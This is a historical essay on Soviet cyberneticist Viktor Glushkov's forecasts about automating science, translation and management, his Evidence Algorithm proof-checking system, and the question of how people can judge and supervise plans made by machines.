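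These successes do not show whether his forecast about physical theories was right, because such theories have to agree with nature as well as with their own axioms. Testing that agreement requires experiments, which Glushkov also wanted to automate. In 1982 he said his ultimate goal was a system in which computers design an experiment, set up the apparatus, process the results, test the old theories and, if necessary, build new ones. The system would produce a finished scientific paper, at first in dialogue with people and later independently.

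He also saw a limit to such a system. If processing the results takes half the time of an experiment, he said, automating that part can at most double the experiment's speed. He gave the example of a laser fusion reactor that the physicist Nikolai Basov was developing. A computer processed the results in about a day, but tuning the apparatus took half a year, so even an infinitely fast computer would have saved only about half a percent of the time. Glushkov therefore wanted robots to do the tuning. The same limit applies to using theorem-proving machines to relieve the shortage of scientists he had predicted in 1962, since many scientists spend much of their time on apparatus.

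### Translation

Glushkov's 1962 list of future tasks for machines also included translating languages, abstracting scientific articles and answering questions about patents. He later recalled being more cautious than his colleagues, according to Boris Malinovsky's history of Soviet computing (1995). Yuri Revich writes that Malinovsky took the first-person stories in it from an account Glushkov gave a journalist in 1974 and from the recordings of January 1982.

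In 1959, Glushkov recalls, he asked a former student, A. A. Stognii, to teach the "Kiev" computer to understand ordinary language. Before long they could talk to it as if to a small child, and it made similar mistakes. Early translation programs elsewhere looked just as promising. Their developers assumed that, as in the older sciences, having the idea was about 40 percent of the work. If the idea had taken two years, they expected to carry it out in three more and then have a program better than any human translator.

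Glushkov said that in cybernetics the idea might be only 0.01 percent of the work. He can't have meant this as an estimate, since two years spent on the idea would then imply 20,000 years in all. He made the point more soberly when he mocked people who had asked for 2,000 people and promised an intelligent machine in five years. He suggested that a realistic request would have been for 10,000 people and 25, 30 or 100 years, which is at least 25 times as much labour, and that nobody would have agreed to it.

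His claim to have made no such forecasts is literally true of the 1962 article. But by calling the basic principles of translation clear, he invited readers to think most of the work was done, the mistake he later saw in others.

The history of his own language program supports his later view. He presented it in Munich in 1962 at a congress of the International Federation for Information Processing, where by his own account it caused a sensation. The program worked out which words belonged together in meaning, so it could identify "The chair stands on the ceiling" as grammatical but absurd. Glushkov thought it should have led to machine translation. But Stognii moved to another subject, Glushkov lacked the time to continue, and the work lapsed.

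Machines now translate and summarise texts every day, as Glushkov expected. They use programs that learned from enormous amounts of text rather than a complete set of rules written by linguists. Glushkov did not specify his "basic principles" in 1962. If he meant rules of that kind, as his account of programming suggests, his forecast came true for a different reason from the one he gave.

### Design and the arts

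Glushkov counted design as creative work, and *Automated systems for creative processes in scientific research, design, and robotics* (Glushkov, Stognii and Biba, 1981) lists it beside research. In the 1982 recordings he describes a system for builders in Kyiv that automatically produced drawings, project documents and cost estimates. He was more cautious about automating the design of computers. Machines could refine and optimise a design in ways that people could not manage by hand, but a person still had to supply the initial concept. The difference between refining a design and conceiving one resembles the difference between routing a railway and inventing a theory, since a machine can improve a design once people have said what would make it better.

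He made no comparable forecast about music or poetry in the 1962 article or the 1982 recordings. He may have said more in a popular 1968 monograph on the future of cybernetics, which Readex's *Once and Future Soviet Cybernetics* (2014) lists. He was interested in poetry, and once won a bet that he could recite it for ten hours without stopping. His general claim that machines can model any form of human thought would seem to cover a poet's thinking. Turning a poem into numbers is easy, but his claim leaves open how a machine would learn the harder task of judging whether the poem is any good.

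In the lecture that Berg and colleagues reprinted, Kolmogorov complained that popular accounts of machines composing music or writing poetry sometimes rested on an oversimplified idea of human creativity. But he did not think creativity was beyond explanation, and he added that understanding how it works would take nothing away from the value and beauty of what people create.

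## How were people and computers to think together, and who was to decide?

On 21 April 1971 Glushkov published an article called "To Man the Human, to the Machine the Machine's" in the weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta*. The title comes almost word for word from Norbert Wiener, who had adapted the Gospel saying about Caesar in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) to describe how people and computers should share work. The phrase is hard to disagree with because it doesn't specify which tasks are human. Pikhorovych and Samarskyi list the article by title only, along with "Cybernetics and Artificial Intelligence", an essay of about twenty pages in a 1978 collection.

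In "Man and Automated Control", Glushkov wrote that the computer drafts possible decisions, while people choose among them and take responsibility for the choice. His daughter Vera later found a manuscript, "Man and the Automation of Management", marked for *Voprosy filosofii* and dated 18 April 1975, which is probably the same article. An English translation came out in 1976, and a work with the manuscript's title appeared in the posthumous collection *Cybernetics: Questions of Theory and Practice* (1986).

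Two phrases from Western writers would suit this position. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described an "intelligence-amplifier" in 1956, and the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote of "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960. Glushkov probably knew Ashby's phrase, because in the 1982 recordings he recalls studying an American collection on automata in Russian translation, almost certainly the one that contained Ashby's essay. But neither phrase occurs in the recordings or the 1976 article. He came closest in 1963, when he wrote of the things people create to strengthen their intellectual power. The comparison of the computer to a hammer or a microscope is Pikhorovich's.

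### The manager's share

In the 1976 article, Glushkov wanted automation to relieve managers of routine and leave them the creative work, including devising better ways to manage. A computer could quickly draw up a set of alternatives, he wrote, but this in no way freed people from making the decision or taking responsibility for it. He may have cared more about responsibility than about the quality of a machine's choices, since a machine cannot be penalized for its decisions. He did not argue that it would choose badly.

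He also wanted designers to specify every manager's actions as exactly as the machine's operations. Management would then run at the pace of a conveyor belt, and inspectors could catch managers who decided too late or failed to act. Such faults often went unpunished because they were hard to prove. A factory could also use the same records to trace a faulty product to the person responsible weeks or months later. He reported that synchronising the preparatory shops at the Kirov works in Leningrad had nearly doubled labour productivity in tractor production.

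Glushkov saw that such a rhythm could wear workers down, and he asked for less monotonous jobs and regular attention to their criticisms. He did not discuss how the rhythm affected managers' judgement, though a manager who will get in trouble for deciding late has a good reason to accept the first draft on the screen.

He also proposed using computers to pool the judgement of many people, a technique he called the "collective brain". Suppose a ministry wants to know how workers' attitude to their work will change. Nobody can measure this as a number, so experts grade it "very good", "satisfactory" and so on. They also grade the hundreds or thousands of factors that may affect it, such as bonuses, labour law and propaganda. For each factor, specialists list the conditions under which its grade would change, and if they disagree, the organisers must include both camps. The computer combines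 the answers and works out how the grades will develop over time. Glushkov compared the computer's role to chairing a conference with thousands of speakers, too many to bring together in a hall.

To influence events as well as forecast them, a small group of experts and officials identifies the factors that a law or order can change directly. The group proposes several courses of action, runs the computer "conference" on each, looks into the reasons for the results and chooses the most satisfactory course. Glushkov noted that this finds the best of the options tried, not necessarily the best possible. He said that the technique had proved effective in managing science and technology, and that a second version could handle any social process, but he gave no forecasts that readers could compare with events.

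Glushkov hoped the circle of experts would eventually include everyone able and willing to contribute, and called this a step towards democratic management. It would have been a limited step. A welder could say how a new bonus would affect work in the shop, but the small group would still decide which options to test and what counted as satisfactory. Glushkov wanted people to choose the general goals, but in practice this technique would have left that choice to a few of them.

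His last book, *Principles of Paperless Informatics* (1982), covered more than management. Polyak (2023), in *Сбывшиеся и несбывшиеся прогнозы академика Глушкова* ("Academician Glushkov's Fulfilled and Unfulfilled Forecasts"), describes it as a study of electronic documents in which Glushkov argues for computerising every side of life. Electronic documents would give managers and computers far more information, but would not determine which of the two should act on it.

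### What a machine finds obvious

Glushkov's most concrete design for shared thinking was the Evidence Algorithm, a computer assistant for mathematicians. Lyaletski and Verchinine, former members of the team, tell its history in *Evidence Algorithm and System for Automated Deduction* (2010). Glushkov told them he pursued it partly because, as an algebraist, he had needed help checking long, routine calculations, and partly to push the computers of the day to their limits.

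Glushkov started from the axioms of a theory, which are evident even to a beginner, as are results that follow from them in one simple logical step. After many such steps, a result may no longer be evident to a person, but it can still count as evident for a program that can take all the steps unaided. If people then give the program lemmas, rules of thumb and standard methods of proof, more and more theorems can count as evident for it.

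A three-line proof that the square of any odd number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8 shows how people and computers would divide the work. The proof is not one of Glushkov's.

1. Let n be odd, so that n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k.
2. Then n² = 4k(k + 1) + 1.
3. So n² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8.

The program can get line 1 from the definition of an odd number and line 2 by multiplying out. Line 3 has a gap, because it needs k(k + 1) to be even. A mathematician sees this at once, since one of any two neighbouring whole numbers is even. A program equipped with only definitions and algebra might fail here and request help. The mathematician would then add the line "either k or k + 1 is even", which the program could prove by treating even and odd k separately. If somebody stored this fact as a lemma and the program had a way to find it when needed, the program could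 accept line 3 unaided the next time.

The mathematician chose the theorem and thought of writing n² in a form that contains k(k + 1), and the program checked that no step was missing. But the program cannot verify the axioms. If they contradict one another, every statement follows from them, and the program could also "prove" that the remainder is 3.

Glushkov's plans for the machine changed over time. In 1962 he argued that a fairly simple procedure could construct several elementary proofs in group theory, the algebra of symmetries. His colleagues studied proofs in textbooks and articles, and by 1964 they had a program on the Ural-1 computer that searched for such proofs itself. When he named the project in 1970, he wrote of "automated" instead of "automatic" proving and asked how to build an environment where a mathematician could work interactively with the machine.

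A new team then developed a formal language with nouns and adjectives as well as logical symbols. Their system turned each sentence into a logical formula, and team member A. Zhezherun wrote a program that used the formulas to translate mathematical statements between Russian and English. Lyaletski and Verchinine say the program worked surprisingly well. This fits Kolmogorov's view that faultless translation needs a language with complete and unambiguous rules.

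The full system first ran in 1976–77, and in 1980 Glushkov named it the System for Automated Deduction, or SAD. It went through a text sentence by sentence, gathered the earlier statements each one depended on, and tried to prove it. If it failed, it prompted the user for help. After Glushkov died in 1982, the team lost its privileged position at the institute, and by 1987 it had broken up. Work resumed in 1998 on an English version, which has since checked proofs of several well-known theorems, including the Chinese remainder theorem and the irrationality of the square root of any prime.

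SAD still lacked much of the background knowledge that people treat as obvious. *The Elfe System* (2018), which presents a SAD-influenced proof checker for undergraduates, notes that SAD had no background library on functions and so could not handle a student's proof that a function is injective (never gives the same value for two different inputs). Naproche, a proof checker developed in Bonn, later adopted SAD's language and much of its code.

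The MIR computers belonged to the same plan. In his recordings, Glushkov says that he put automated reasoning at the centre of his work on artificial intelligence, with algebra as the first stage, and wanted each stage to produce a machine that was useful in itself. The MIR-2 went into production in 1969. According to Horokhovskyi's *Мій Глушков* ("My Glushkov", 2023), it was the first Soviet-built computer that users could work with in dialogue, through a display and a light pen. It manipulated formulas in the Analitik language, and in this work it kept up with general-purpose computers that had hundreds of times its nominal speed and memory. Glushkov later put Analitik's main designer, V. Bodnarchuk, in charge of the new Evidence Algorithm team.

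AI models that prove open conjectures have since reversed the roles in Glushkov's design. The model writes the argument, a separate program can check it, and the mathematician has to make sure the theorem proved is the one people wanted.

### Recording a person

Pikhorovych and Samarskyi say Glushkov originated the idea of "information immortality", a much closer union of mind and machine in which a computer could record anyone's consciousness and keep it working after the person's death. They do not quote him on it or say when, where or to whom he proposed it. None of the nineteen titles in their list of his philosophical articles mentions it. He does not raise it even in the recordings he made in the month he died. Dubrovsky, in *Кибернетическое бессмертие* ("Cybernetic Immortality"), defends a similar idea as a genuine scientific problem and names six supporters "and others", but not Glushkov.

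The two critics call the idea naive. They hold that consciousness is not a function of the single brain, so a copy of one brain would not continue a person's consciousness. *Can We Copy the Mind?* (2013) objects instead that a mind exists only while it is working, and that a working copy would inevitably come to differ from the original. But living people change too, and nobody concludes that they have died. Duplication is a harder problem, because if technicians can start one copy they can start two, and the two cannot both be the same dead person.

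Glushkov's own January 1963 article raises another difficulty. He could not rule out that the rules of thought are infinite in number. If they are, a model can match the brain only for a limited time, and a copy meant to run forever would eventually stop matching it.

The idea is also hard to reconcile with his view that machines are only tools. If the recording is only an informational model, people can use it like an archive, but the dead person has not survived. If the person has survived, the program is somebody rather than a tool, and would presumably have a say in setting society's general goals, a role Glushkov reserved for people.

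### Judging a plan one could not have made

The division of labour in the 1976 article works only if the people who decide can tell a good plan from a bad one. Glushkov had encountered this problem around 1960, when his staff linked the "Kiev" computer by telegraph to a steelworks in Dniprodzerzhynsk. Glushkov recalled that a melt in the converter took 12 to 14 minutes, and the operator had to stop it when the steel contained 0.3 percent carbon. Steel with too little carbon was fit only for making beds, so operators stopped early and waited 30 to 40 minutes for an analysis. The computer's advice on running the process raised output by at least 10 percent.

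The operator still turned the controls. Glushkov explained that no director would let a machine he could not understand run a converter when a failure could cost tens of millions of roubles, and asked who would answer for it if the steel solidified inside. The operator stayed because of trust and liability, not because his judgment was better than the machine's. At several plants Glushkov's staff arranged contests in which the best operators ran production alone for three days and any operator ran it with the machine's advice for another three. Glushkov recalled that the assisted operators did much better at every plant, but these trials had also helped to sell his machines.

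A director could therefore judge the advice without understanding it, by comparing output. This works when results come quickly and mistakes do little harm, but a ministry cannot compare two fifteen-year plans by testing each for three days.

Some plans are easier to check than to find. In the earlier example of two farms and two factories, the cheapest plan for moving the sugar beet cost 500 roubles. To prove that it is the cheapest, a computer can print a price for each place, in this case 0 for farm A, 2 for farm B, 1 for factory P and 2 for factory Q. Every route costs at least as much per tonne as the prices of its two ends added together. The route from A to P costs 1 rouble and its prices add up to 1. The cost and the sum are 2 and 2 for A to Q, 3 and 3 for B to P, and 7 and 4 for B to Q. Since 100 tonnes leave each farm and 100 reach each factory, every plan must cost at least 100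 × (0 + 2 + 1 + 2) = 500 roubles.

The mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had introduced prices of this kind into Soviet planning theory in 1939. A clerk can check them with simple arithmetic, even for a plan that only a computer could have found. But the check does not show whether transport cost was the right thing to minimise. If beet spoils while it waits for a freight car, a plan with higher transport costs may be better.

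Glushkov had firm views on how to judge delegated work, though he applied them to people rather than machines. He thought proper leadership would be impossible if a director overturned a decision after a five-minute talk when a deputy had spent hours on it. He left individual decisions alone, watched overall indicators and looked for the causes of mistakes in the way a deputy worked. After his deputies had failed for six months to allocate rooms at the institute, he devised a procedure with fixed standards and priorities. It produced the allocation "almost automatically", so he or a deputy only had to sign it. He also suggested having a program pick rooms at random for inspection each week and taking some space away from departments found wasting it.

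People could treat a machine's plans the same way, by setting the rules, signing the result and checking a sample. This suits rooms, where waste is common and does little harm, but random checks easily miss a rare disaster. If one decision in a thousand is disastrous and inspectors examine fifty, they have about a 5 percent chance of finding a disastrous one. The signature also adds little, because the real decision is the choice of priorities.

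An institute could let a machine lead some of its research projects, with people supervising. That would go beyond the 1976 arrangement, because a project leader makes many choices along the way. The machine's role would be closer to that of Glushkov's deputies. If the supervisors relied on other machines to rate the work, they would also be delegating part of the judging.

People can still set the most general goals under such an arrangement, as Glushkov said they always would. But to revise a goal sensibly, they need to know the results of pursuing it, and they may depend on machines for that too. The "collective brain" gave them some protection, because its forecasts came from human specialists who disagreed with one another, and officials could ask them why.
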